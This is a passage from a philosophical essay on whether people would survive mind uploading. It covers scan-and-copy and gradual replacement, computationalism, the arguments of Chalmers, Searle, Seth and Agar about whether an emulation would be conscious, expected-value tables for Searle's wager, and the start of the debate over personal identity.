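# Mind uploading as survival: why some people accept it, why others refuse it, and what this means for extrapolating human values

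## What accepting an upload would mean

Mind uploading means recording a brain in enough detail to run its workings on a computer, and then running them. The running program is called an emulation. Nobody has uploaded a human being yet, but people already disagree sharply about whether the uploaded person would survive as the emulation or die.

Suppose a patient with a clear mind and an untreatable illness has a few days to live. Her doctor offers to scan her whole brain, which would destroy it. A computer would then use the scan to run an emulation, with a camera, a microphone and a voice, or with a simulated body in simulated surroundings. The emulation would answer to her name, remember her childhood and, if asked, report that the procedure had worked. *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, by the philosopher Sebastian Gäb, opens with much the same scene. Some people would accept the offer and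 consider themselves rescued, while others would say that the scan had killed the patient a few days early.

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) trace it to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones without any break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its inhabitants' minds between one manufactured body and the next. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made the first careful technical analysis in 1989, and at about the same time the roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his book *Mind Children*.

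### Kinds of uploading

The patient's doctor is offering scan-and-copy uploading, in which a machine scans the brain in one operation and the emulation starts from that record. The most widely discussed method is destructive, meaning that the scan would destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin layers and image each layer to record the neurons and their connections. Software would then trace the cells from layer to layer and build a working model. The experts at the Oxford workshop mostly thought that the images would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

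In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causal steps that lead to them. To emulate a brain, builders would need an inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not have to understand how the brain produces thought. The economist Robin Hanson, writing in the transhumanist magazine Extropy (1994), compared this to porting software, because a programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding the program itself.

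Non-destructive scanning would produce the same record and leave the patient alive. Sandberg and Bostrom found that, of the methods that stay outside the skull, only magnetic resonance imaging could work even in principle, and in living tissue the drift of water molecules limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, more than a thousand times too coarse. Philosophers care about this kind of uploading anyway because it leads to branching, in which two or more later people continue one person at the same time. A woman who wakes from the scan still dying, and hears that her emulation is doing well, may wonder whether she would have survived destructive uploading.

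In gradual replacement, the patient stays awake while artificial parts take over from her brain cells one by one. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a version with tiny robots. Each robot attaches to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections, takes its place, and perhaps transfers the processing to a computer by radio. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that gradual replacement will come first. The equipment would have to read a living, changing brain and connect with it while it worked, and anyone who could build such equipment could also use it for the simpler job of taking a brain apart and recording it.

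Whether someone would accept uploading can depend on the kind offered. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber calls people optimists if they believe we can survive uploading and pessimists if they believe we cannot. Selective optimists think we can survive some kinds, such as gradual replacement, but not others, such as scan-and-copy. Chalmers comes close to that position, because he is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement but unsure about the destructive scan. The dying patient has no gradual option, so a selective optimist in her position would have to refuse.

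### Computationalism and the pattern view

The belief that the mind is a kind of software, to which informal discussion tends to trace acceptance, combines two claims. Computationalism is the view that to have a mind is to carry out the right computation, in whatever material. If it is true, and the scan has captured the right details, the patient's emulation has a mind very like hers. The pattern view is the further claim that a person survives wherever the right pattern of memory and character continues, even in new material. Concluding that the emulation is the patient, rather than someone with a similar mind, requires the pattern view or something close to it.

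Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation as Chalmers and, if organisation fixes consciousness, the same conscious states. Yet if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. A system's organisation may therefore determine what kind of mind it has without determining whose mind it is. This does not refute the pattern view, because its defenders can answer that the twin merely resembles Chalmers, while an emulation would descend from the patient's own brain through the scan, so her pattern would really continue in it. But the example does show that accepting computationalism is not enough to establish the pattern view.

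The philosopher Susan Schneider told the interviewer Clay Farris Naff, in *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, that cognitive science increasingly shows the brain to be "a computational engine", and that reverse-engineering it could in principle produce sophisticated artificial minds. But in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she warns that uploading can amount to death. She uses the example of Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has an inoperable brain tumour and pays for a scan that will put him into an android body. The scan works, but Jake climbs out of the tube as ill as before and realises that someone else has got the healthy future. Since the android and the scanned man have the same pattern and cannot both be Jake, Schneider concludes that having the pattern is not sufficient for being Jake.

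A person can also hold the pattern view and reject computationalism. Suppose a man thinks that his pattern is what counts for survival, but that only a biological brain can have thoughts and feelings. He would happily step into a teletransporter, the science-fiction device that takes a body apart and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, because the duplicate would have a biological brain. He would refuse to be uploaded to a computer because the upload would not have one.

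Schneider offers an explanation for why people conflate the two claims. Someone who thinks the mind is a program will naturally suppose that a person lasts as long as the program does. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whom she quotes, leans toward this view when he writes that "I am rather like the pattern that water makes in a stream". Philosophers of mind mostly leave personal identity to another subfield, so few of them challenge the inference. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Gäb separates two assumptions behind uploading, a psychological account of what a person is and a theory of what mental states are, but then labels the second "computational or patternist".

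### Four questions before signing

Chalmers divides the patient's worry, "will I survive?", into whether the emulation will be conscious and whether it will be her. Sandberg and Bostrom's table of success criteria has separate entries for accurately emulating an individual brain, producing a conscious mind and continuing a person. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, also lists consciousness in artificial systems alongside personal identity and the "copy problem". These distinctions lead to three questions: whether the emulation is accurate, whether it is conscious, and whether it is the patient or at least preserves what she cares about. A fourth question is whether she wants that life.

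Sandberg and Bostrom count the emulation of an individual as a success if its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain, and if it retains most of the person's memories and skills. That may not be enough for a patient who cares about the memories that would be missing. In a harder test, people who know the patient would question the emulation and see whether they could tell its answers from hers. Because brains are noisy and perhaps chaotic, the emulation would only have to stay within the range of what she might have done. Both tests assume that below some level of detail, finer events make no difference to how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such level.

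An accurate emulation would behave as if it had feelings because the patient does, so its behaviour cannot show that it has any. Some philosophers hold that the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness in any material, while others hold that consciousness is essentially biological. If the latter are right, the computer would imitate the patient perfectly, but it would contain no one who could be said to have survived.

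Views on personal identity fall into three main families. On the biological view, a person is a living organism, or depends on the same living brain, and ends when it does. Someone who holds this view will expect the patient to die in the scanner. On psychological views, a person lasts as long as the right continuity of memory, character and other mental states; the pattern view is a version that allows a person to continue in new material. Someone who holds a psychological view will probably expect the patient to survive if the emulation is conscious. On the further-fact view, survival is a fact beyond bodily and psychological continuity, such as the presence of the same soul. A believer in souls may think that no examination of the emulation could settle whether the patient survived.

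The question also has a looser form, because some philosophers think strict identity is not what a person should care about. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion covers both forms, since it is met if the emulation is either numerically the same person as the patient or a "surviving continuer". The practical mark of success is that the patient could rationally look forward to the emulation's future, or dread it, as she would her own.

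Whether she wants that life is a separate question that philosophical discussions of survival easily skip. Hanson's *Extropy* article gives her reasons on both sides. Emulations could save backups and come close to immortality, if they could pay for it, and they could spend their leisure in any virtual surroundings they liked. They could also copy themselves cheaply, and Hanson expected the copies to compete for work until wages fell to the lowest any of them would accept. Thieves might run stolen copies as slaves, and torture would leave no physical trace. He advised anyone tempted to be copied many times to consider how much they value life "when it is hard and alien". These are one economist's forecasts from 1994, and they assume that emulations arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, but a patient could reasonably hesitate without believing every detail.

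Answering "no" to any of the four questions is enough reason to refuse. Four more hypothetical patients have the same illness and receive the same offer.

Suppose a retired microscopist is a computationalist, holds the pattern view and would love to go on living. After thirty years of looking at sliced brain tissue, she thinks the scan will miss chemical details on which her moods and memories depend. Hanson himself expected emulations that got such details wrong, for example the hormonal regulation of emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide.

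A vet expects the scan to produce a flawless imitation of him, but he believes the imitation would feel nothing because only living tissue can feel.

A woman down the corridor has an identical twin sister. She thinks the emulation will be accurate and conscious, and she wishes it well. But she also thinks it will be someone else, much as her sister is, and that she herself will be dead.

The last of them, a widower, believes that he would wake up inside the computer, but he does not want to. His wife is dead, his friends are dying, and he dislikes the idea that a company could copy him or switch him off.

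A survey with a single yes-or-no question would record the same answer from all four, though only the vet rejects computationalism. Computationalism removes only one of the reasons for refusing, so it is at best a rough generalisation to say that computationalists are the people who accept uploading.

### Belief, preference and approval

The microscopist, the vet and the twin disagree with a patient who signs about what would happen. The widower might share all her beliefs and only want something different. Better scans could change the microscopist's mind, but the widower could keep his view whatever anyone discovers about brains.

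People's willingness to upload may also not match their beliefs about whether they would survive it. Gäb argues that nobody knows what makes an experience his own and not another's, so he has no idea whether he would still exist after an upload. He still answers the question in his title with "Probably yes", because a dying man has nothing to lose. Chalmers is most inclined to think that destructive uploading would be survival, but he says he is unsure enough to hesitate before undergoing it. He is therefore more reluctant to upload than Gäb, despite being more hopeful about survival.

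Simple arithmetic makes sense of such cases. Let *p* be the patient's probability that the emulation would be accurate, conscious and her, *v* the value to her of the life it would have, and *r* the value of the time she has left without the scan. If a failed upload is worth nothing to her and she cares only about her own future, she should accept when *p* × *v* is greater than *r*. Suppose she gives accuracy a probability of 0.8, consciousness 0.7 if the emulation is accurate, and survival 0.5 if it is both. Then *p* is 0.28, so she thinks the upload will probably fail. She may still accept if she has only a few bad days left, but accepting would be rash if she were forty and healthy. If she expects the emulation to be tortured, *v* is negative, and she has more reason to refuse the surer she is that she would survive.

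People who sign up to be uploaded don't necessarily hope to survive, either. Schneider remarks that people who did not believe they would live on might still sign up if they wanted a replacement for themselves. A mother, for example, might want her children to have someone to talk to.

All of this concerns willingness to upload oneself. Moral approval is the judgement that someone may upload, and a person can have one without the other. The widower would refuse to be scanned but might defend his neighbour's right to it. A trade unionist might think the law should ban uploading because cheap emulated labour would lower wages, yet want the scan himself when he had three days to live. Hanson expected both willingness and disapproval on a large scale. He thought some people would upload even if it destroyed their brains, and that voters alarmed by competition from "machine-people" might demand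 a ban. Asking people whether uploading is wrong therefore measures something different from asking whether they would do it, and researchers often ask only one of these questions.

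## Whether an emulation would be conscious

The vet who refused the scan expected a perfect imitation of himself that would feel nothing. If he is right, a better scanner would not help him, and he does not need to work out what personal identity is, because there would be nobody in the computer for him to be. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, considers the objection that people survive dreamless sleep and even comas, so a person might also survive as an emulation without experiences. He doubts it, and adds that such survival would lack what makes surviving worthwhile. A sleeper also normally regains consciousness, which the vet's emulation would never have.

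An emulation is conscious in the relevant sense if there is something it is like to be that emulation, for example if it feels pain when it reports pain. Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter", and that even if we had a complete physical description of a mouse, it seems we would still not know what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything. The emulation's behaviour cannot settle the question either, so we have to rely on arguments about what sort of system can have experiences.

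### The computationalist's argument

The case for a conscious emulation has three premises.

1. Everything in the brain that matters to the mind works in a way that a computer can reproduce.
2. The scan and the software capture all of it, so that for every relevant part of the brain the emulation has a part that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, with the same connections to the rest.
3. Any system with the same causal organisation as a conscious brain is conscious.

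If all three are true, the emulation is conscious. Chalmers calls a system that meets the second condition a functional isomorph of the brain, and he assumes for the sake of argument that one is possible. Some people deny that it is, and *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) cites several authors who think that life or experience may have properties that no algorithm can fully describe. That would be a worse obstacle than the microscopist's missing chemical details, because better scanning would not remove it.

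Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third premise, which recent writers call computational functionalism. Chalmers expresses the same idea by calling consciousness an "organizational invariant", a property that depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. Computing is such a property and wetness is not, so a simulated computer really computes, while a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the example of a pocket calculator, since a simulated one really does add and multiply. The rainstorm is therefore not an objection to uploading unless we already know that consciousness, like wetness, depends on what a system is made of.

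Chalmers supports the third premise by arguing that nobody has any idea how either a silicon system or a lump of neurons could be conscious, and that he knows of no principled difference between them that would let only one be conscious. He concludes that we should by default allow that both can be. The vet could answer that he knows his brain produces experience, even though he doesn't know how, and that he has no comparable evidence about any computer.

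The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, a blog post defending uploading, says research has shown that consciousness makes information available throughout the brain and supports planning and other high-level thinking. It argues that an exact emulation would do these things too, and that each of us knows from our own case that a system which does them has experiences. The post adds that nothing in neuroscience suggests the material matters. But all this evidence comes from living brains, so it could hardly have shown whether living tissue is necessary. The post also mentions cochlear implants, which process sound digitally and whose users remain conscious, but it concedes that someone could object that surgeons have not yet replaced any part of the brain that consciousness needs. Until surgeons do, computationalists have to rely on thought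 experiments about such a replacement.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's main argument for the third premise uses gradual replacement. Whether the same person survives is a separate question. Suppose tiny robots replace the dying patient's neurons one by one with artificial parts that send exactly the signals the neurons would have sent. Every remaining neuron receives its usual inputs, so the patient moves and talks as she would have without the operation. At the end she has no neurons left but still says she is conscious. Her experience must have disappeared all at once, faded away or stayed throughout.

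Chalmers thinks sudden disappearance is the least plausible. If replacing one part ended a rich conscious life, the robots could replace that part in ten smaller steps, and we could ask again which step ended it. Either the loss would spread over several steps, which would make it a case of fading, or it would happen when the robots replaced something tiny, perhaps one component of one neuron. It is hard to believe that so small a change, with no effect on anything else in the brain, could end a full mental life.

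Gradual fading of consciousness is harder to dismiss. Halfway through the operation, the patient might see a bowl of tomatoes only in shades of grey, yet call them bright red and deny that her sight had changed. Chalmers finds it plausible that she would sincerely believe her experience was unchanged. She would then be conscious but drastically wrong about her own consciousness, even though all her faculties worked normally, unlike those of someone confused by a stroke or a drug. He considers this logically possible but very unlikely. The remaining possibility is that she stays fully conscious throughout, and therefore that the finished emulation is fully conscious too.

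Even if the emulation is conscious, its experiences might differ from hers. Chalmers argues against this with a thought experiment he calls "dancing qualia", qualia being the felt qualities of experience. Suppose an artificial circuit would give the patient blue experiences where her own neurons give her red ones. A surgeon installs the circuit beside the neurons, with a switch between them. Each time he flips the switch, the tomatoes change colour for her. But the two circuits send identical signals to the rest of her brain, so she carries on talking and never notices the change. If it is incredible that her experience could change this much without her noticing, systems with the same organisation must have the same kinds of experience.

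A critic can attack the argument at the start by denying that the artificial parts could be perfect substitutes. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an interview with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, raises the difficulty that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too. That would make the robots' job harder, but Chalmers already requires them to copy anything below the level of the neuron that makes a difference. If metabolism follows computable rules, they can copy its effects as well. To rule out uploading altogether, the critic has to say that a simulated metabolism would not be enough, however accurate it was, which denies the third premise.

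One can also dispute the claim that the patient could not be so wrong about herself. The philosopher Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to notice that they have lost a skill when they fail at something they used to manage. If an electronic assistant inside a patient's head supplied every name she had forgotten, and she did not know it was there, she would never fail and so would have no sign that her mind was shrinking. Agar also imagines surgeons replacing the parts of your brain that do arithmetic, then asking whether multiplying five by five still feels the same. The answer and any intermediate steps would come to mind as before. He thinks you could not tell whether the implant was thinking or merely "number-crunching" and sending results to the conscious part of you.

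I expect the vet would find Agar's description convincing and a computationalist would find it absurd. The set-up guarantees that the patient won't report a change, because reporting one would require some part of her brain to behave differently. Her not reporting one is therefore no evidence that her experience has stayed the same. But if her judgements about her experience could stay exactly the same while the experience gradually disappeared, it is unclear why anybody should trust such judgements today. Chalmers has shown that denying the third premise has a strange consequence, which is a good reason to doubt the denial but does not refute it.

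He also predicts that the question will stop troubling people once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. Suspecting them of being zombies would then seem like suspecting the same of people of another race. He may well be right about what people will believe, but Agar thinks such belief would be weak evidence. Ray Kurzweil had written that machines would convince us they were conscious and would get angry with anyone who doubted it. Agar replies that their skill at convincing people would no more show that they are conscious than a subprime lender's skill at convincing buyers shows that the buyers can afford the mortgage.

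### Simulating a mind and having one

Agar takes his picture of the unconscious emulation from the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, he is locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him sheets of paper covered in squiggles, and the book tells him which squiggles to write in response. The squiggles he receives are questions in Chinese, and his replies are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer, which also just follows rules for manipulating symbols, understands nothing either. In his view, it can simulate thinking without thinking, just as it can simulate a volcano without erupting.

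The natural reply is that Searle is only one component of the room. Nobody thinks a single neuron understands Chinese, and it would be no surprise if the man with the rule book didn't understand it either, even if the whole system of man, book and paper did. Many people find it hard to accept that a room could understand Chinese, but an emulation also differs from the room Searle describes. His rule book matches questions to answers by a method that might have nothing in common with how a Chinese speaker's brain arrives at them. The patient's emulation would go through the same internal steps as her brain.

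Ned Block's "Chinese Nation" is a closer analogy to an emulation than Searle's Chinese Room. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* notes that Searle asks the reader to imagine carrying out the program personally, whereas Block relies on the common-sense thought that a whole nation would not have a mind. If each citizen did the work of one neuron and passed signals to the right neighbours, the population would share a brain's organisation, yet it seems ridiculous that the country as a whole could have a headache. A defender of Chalmers's argument cannot easily avoid this consequence, because people with radios could in principle replace the patient's neurons just as robots could. Most computationalists will say that our intuitions about nations are poor evidence, since a brain would look equally unpromising to someone who wandered among its cells. That seems to me a fair answer, but it also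 weakens any argument that relies on our finding fading experience incredible.

### Whether the hardware matters

Searle's argument targets programs in general. Other theories allow artificial consciousness but make it depend on the machine. The best known is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It identifies consciousness with a physical system's integrated information, roughly how much its parts, acting together, constrain the system's past and future states beyond what the parts would do separately. On this theory, whether the patient's emulation was conscious would depend on how the computer's components affect one another, not on what the program described.

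In an ordinary computer, a small number of processors work through the simulated neurons, and each electronic component directly affects only a few others. Supporters of the theory therefore expect such a machine to have almost no consciousness, whatever it is running. But a network of artificial neurons physically connected like the patient's own could be as conscious as she is. The theory thus distinguishes two cases that Chalmers treats alike. If the robots stayed in the patient's skull and took over the physical interactions of her neurons, she might remain conscious. If they sent all the processing to a computer by radio, her experience would vanish, though she would go on describing it as before. Supporters of the theory have to accept the kind of undetected loss that Chalmers finds hard to believe.

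Agar suggests that hardware might also matter because of its speed. Electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses, and Kurzweil looked forward to minds that would think thousands or millions of times faster than ours. But we are not aware of the very fast processes in our own brains, such as those that work out where to put a hand to catch a tennis ball, so Agar thinks there may be a speed above which consciousness is impossible. The evidence for this is weak, because those processes are fast compared with other events in the same brain, whereas an emulation could speed everything up equally. Agar also recognises that the computer could be run more slowly, and a dying patient who wants to survive would not need the extra speed.

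### Whether a mind has to be alive

Chalmers said he knew of no principled difference between brains and computers that would make only one of them conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) proposes one, that brains belong to living organisms. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living things that have to keep themselves going, so computation may not be enough. This view, which he calls a form of biological naturalism, is about consciousness and is separate from the biological view of personal identity. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds a similar position. In *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, he describes the belief that minds do not depend on what supports them as a "bizarre consequence" of the success of computer science. For him, the foundation of experience is what it is like to be a particular kind of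 organism in a particular state.

Seth is mainly concerned with artificial intelligence, which he thinks is unlikely to become conscious on its present course, though he finds consciousness more plausible as systems become more like brains or more like living things. An emulation would be a hard case for him because it would be as much like a brain as a program can be, but it would not be alive unless a simulated body with a simulated metabolism counts. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* gives both sides of the question of whether such a simulation is enough. A computer can represent hunger, temperature and the rest of the body's self-regulation, but the numbers in its memory are not the physiological processes themselves, so something important to experience might be missing. However, the physical difference alone does not show that anything important is missing, since the simulated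 processes might do the same job.

Seth's article appeared with commentaries by other researchers, and even sympathetic ones disagreed with him about which property of living things matters for consciousness. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of biological naturalism but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, agrees that the science of artificial consciousness needs a view like Seth's, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Seth's view to refuse uploading, because if the crucial property is some kind of self-maintenance or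 prediction, engineers might build a machine that has it. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, arguing that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what can be conscious.

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) notes that the brain performs computations at many levels, and that only some of them seem to involve experience. Computationalists, who think computation produces consciousness, therefore also have to explain why locating a sound feels like something when so much of the processing behind it doesn't. This matters a great deal for deciding whether a chatbot is conscious, but less for uploading, because an accurate emulation would copy every level, including whichever one matters for consciousness.

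### Whether a computer computes by itself

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner raises a different objection, which does not rely on biology. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they count as ones and zeros only because somebody has decided which ranges of voltage to treat as the same symbol. Lerchner concludes that computation is a description of a physical process, not something that happens in addition to it, and that only a conscious "mapmaker" can supply the description. He argues that computation therefore cannot produce consciousness, because there is no computation unless a conscious being already exists. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it is made of, never because of its program.

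Two papers from June 2026 contain what I think is the best computationalist reply. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* accepts that a system does not compute something just because an observer can interpret it that way, and proposes tests that do not depend on observers. We would interfere with one part of the machine and record how the other parts changed. The pattern of effects exists whether or not anyone has assigned meanings to the machine's voltages, and if it is the pattern that matters in a brain, the machine has what it needs to be conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* uses this to answer the objection that simulating consciousness does not produce it. The paper agrees that a device which only reproduced a person's outward behaviour might lack the inner mechanism required for consciousness, but it does not follow that no artificial system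 could have that mechanism. If one does, the difference in material is no reason to deny that it is conscious.

Critics can use the same tests against ordinary computers. The first paper observes that changing the light, temperature or chemistry around a graphics processor simulating photosynthesis does not affect its components as it would affect a leaf. Someone might say the same about a graphics processor emulating the patient. If we interfered with the simulated neurons, the others would respond just as hers would, but if we interfered with the transistors, the results might look nothing like a brain. The tests do not specify which of these interventions to perform, so the first paper leaves the dispute between biology and functionalism open. It recommends judging brain-like and analogue hardware separately from conventional digital machines. It also reports that Block, writing in 2026,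 doubts that introspection alone can show whether the "meat" or its computational role makes us conscious.

So far neither side has a decisive argument. Critics have not identified a feature of living brains that is both necessary for experience and impossible to build, and computationalists have not shown that an ordinary computer would have the right kind of organisation. The patient might reasonably ask the doctor what sort of machine he intended to use, but she would still have to decide without proof that the emulation would be conscious.

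### Searle's wager

Agar thinks this uncertainty is a reason not to upload. He models his argument on Blaise Pascal's wager, which says that even a doubter should try to believe in God, because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. Agar's version, which he calls Searle's wager, is a bet on whether Kurzweil is right that a computer can be conscious or Searle is right that it can't.

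| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with whatever improvements a biological brain allows | You live, with the same improvements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, with much greater powers | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

If you refuse to upload, you live whether Kurzweil or Searle is right. If you upload and Searle is right, the procedure is, in Agar's words, "nothing more than a novel way to commit suicide". Agar allows that you might be 80 per cent sure of Kurzweil's view and argue for it with confidence. But then you should presumably give Searle's view a 20 per cent chance, and Agar thinks that this much doubt, or even less, makes uploading irrational.

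Whether the bet is worth taking depends on how bad it would be to lose and how good it would be to win. Agar expects medicine to advance faster than uploading, so people offered the procedure would already be healthy, with very long lives ahead of them and a great deal to lose. He relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add years to our lives faster than we use them up. He also doubts that these people would gain much. Few of us would exchange a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of the things we want. A healthy life of several centuries might likewise give people most of what they want. And a vastly more intelligent emulation might no longer care about the people its original loved,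 which Agar thinks most parents would find as chilling as being unable to protect their children.

Agar had written that the wager needed only a probability above zero that Searle was right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that if we had to avoid everything that might kill us, we could hardly do anything. The philosopher John Danaher gives examples from Levy's paper in a series of blog posts on the debate. Crossing the road carries some risk of death, and so do the brain implants that Agar recommends as a safer alternative to uploading, since replacing one part of the brain might end consciousness. Levy also thought that Agar had overestimated the chance that uploading would be fatal.

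His other complaint was that Agar changed his point of view halfway through. Agar imagined our descendants, with their long and healthy lives, to show how much people would lose by uploading, but relied on what seems attractive to us now to show how little they would gain. Danaher explains this with Levy's example of a choice between a certain £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of £150 million. Most of us would take the million, but a multimillionaire might prefer the gamble, since another million would hardly change his life. People who had already had centuries of good health might feel the same way about uploading.

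Agar answered in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Danaher, 2014) reports that he conceded that the risk must be large enough, not just above zero. (His 2011 article had already said so a few paragraphs after the sentence about zero.) He then argued that it is large enough. If intelligent people have the same evidence as you and no ulterior motive, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right, and many well-informed people agree with Searle. No outsider could ever check whether an emulation was conscious. At best, the person who uploaded would find out, but only after taking the risk.

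Agar imagines an omniscient being who offers a bet on your philosophical opinions. If they are true you win a little money, and if they are false you die. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not stake his life on it. Danaher objects that this only repeats the wager with other doctrines in place of Searle's. I think the example is also misleading because the prize is so small. Accepting a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for a little money would be foolish, but people sensibly accept much larger risks in surgery when they expect enough extra life in return.

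Agar answered the charge of switching viewpoints by saying that people deciding whether to upload would still be human and could judge only by human values. A man in his fifties may learn bridge because he can picture himself enjoying it in retirement, but nobody can picture the life of a mind spread over half the universe. This reply works better against Kurzweil's hopes than against an ordinary emulation that goes on living much as the patient did. Danaher was also puzzled that Agar's argument relied so much on longevity treatments arriving before uploading. If someone facing the choice doesn't have those treatments, it hardly matters which technology had once seemed likely to come first.

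A commenter in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, an online discussion of Agar's article, reversed the wager by asking why, if we may worry about an undetectable loss of consciousness in the computer, we shouldn't also worry that biological minds undetectably lose consciousness after a few hours unless somebody uploads them. Agar's principle of modesty offers a reason to treat the two worries differently, since serious people have argued for Searle's conclusion and, as far as I know, nobody has argued for the commenter's alternative.

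### Forty years or four days

Invented numbers can show how much the choice depends on the alternative to uploading. A good year of life counts as 1 and death as 0, and a conscious emulation is assumed for now to be the patient. Refusing has the same result whoever is right, so, as in the earlier calculation, uploading is the better choice if the probability of success times the value of the uploaded life is greater than the value of the life given up.

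Suppose a healthy woman has 40 years left and her emulation would live for 100. If every year is worth the same to her and she agrees with Agar's 80 per cent, uploading is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, twice the 40 she would get by refusing. Her 20 per cent doubt alone does not make uploading irrational. Agar's result also requires his claim that extra years bring diminishing benefits. If each year after the first 40 is worth only a tenth as much, the uploaded life is worth 40 + 6 = 46. Uploading is then worth 0.8 × 46 = 36.8, which is less than 40, so she should refuse.

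The dying patient has about four days, or 0.01 years, to live. The table also gives the result for someone like the vet, who thinks the emulation would have only a 5 per cent chance of being conscious.

| | Value of refusing | Uploading, 80% sure | Uploading, 5% sure | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, all years equal | 40 | 80 | 5 | 40% |
| Healthy, later years worth a tenth | 40 | 36.8 | 2.3 | 87% |
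| Dying, all years equal | 0.01 | 80 | 5 | 0.01% |
| Dying, later years worth a tenth | 0.01 | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.02% |

The healthy woman's answer depends on how she values a long life and how sure she is that an emulation would be conscious, but the dying patient's hardly depends on either. Her last days may be precious, especially if she needs them to say goodbye, but even if she values them as much as a good year, a probability of just over 2 per cent is enough to make uploading worthwhile. Agar agrees that uploading could be rational for people with a terminal illness who have little or nothing to lose.

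His appeal to modesty works against him here. If computationalists should take Searle seriously, Searle's followers should take computationalists seriously too, and giving their view a little credence is enough to give the dying vet a reason to sign. He could still refuse if he is practically certain that the emulation would not be conscious, thinks it unwise to let very small probabilities decide such things, or minds what an unconscious imitation would do to his family. But on these numbers, his belief that the emulation would probably feel nothing is not a sufficient reason to refuse.

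The healthy woman could also live her 40 years and then upload, an option missing from Agar's table. If all years are equal and the emulation would last 100 years whenever it started, uploading now gives her 80 expected years, while waiting gives her 40 plus 80 times her chance of reaching the scanner in time. She should wait if that chance is above 50 per cent. With de Grey's medicine, she would have even less reason to hurry. If she could live as long in her own body as in the computer, the uploaded life would have to be more than 25 per cent better to make up for a 20 per cent risk of death.

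These figures assume that a conscious emulation would be the person who was scanned. If the healthy woman gives that only an even chance, her chance of surviving the upload drops from 80 to 40 per cent. Uploading is then worth only as much to her as refusing, even if she counts all years equally. The dying patient would still have strong reason to accept.

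## Whether an emulation would be the same person

The woman with the identical twin has no quarrel with computationalists. She refuses the scan because she thinks the emulation will be somebody else.

"The same" can mean having the same qualities, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or being one and the same thing, which they call numerical identity. Two new cars of the same model are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct, so scratching one leaves the other unmarked. If the emulation is conscious and its mind matches the patient's at the moment of the scan, we can still ask whether it is numerically identical to her and, if it isn't, how much that matters.

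### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers argues both that an emulation would be the same person and that it would not. His pessimistic argument, for the second answer, begins with a scanner that records Dave's brain without damaging it. A computer then runs the emulation, so there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. We naturally think that BioDave has a right to Dave's possessions and friends and that DigiDave does not, and the obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave.

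1. If the scan spares Dave's brain, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan spares the brain, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So if the scan destroys Dave's brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both cases. He comes from the same record and runs on the same computer. The cases differ only in whether BioDave, who is in another room, is killed, and it would be odd if killing him could turn DigiDave into Dave.

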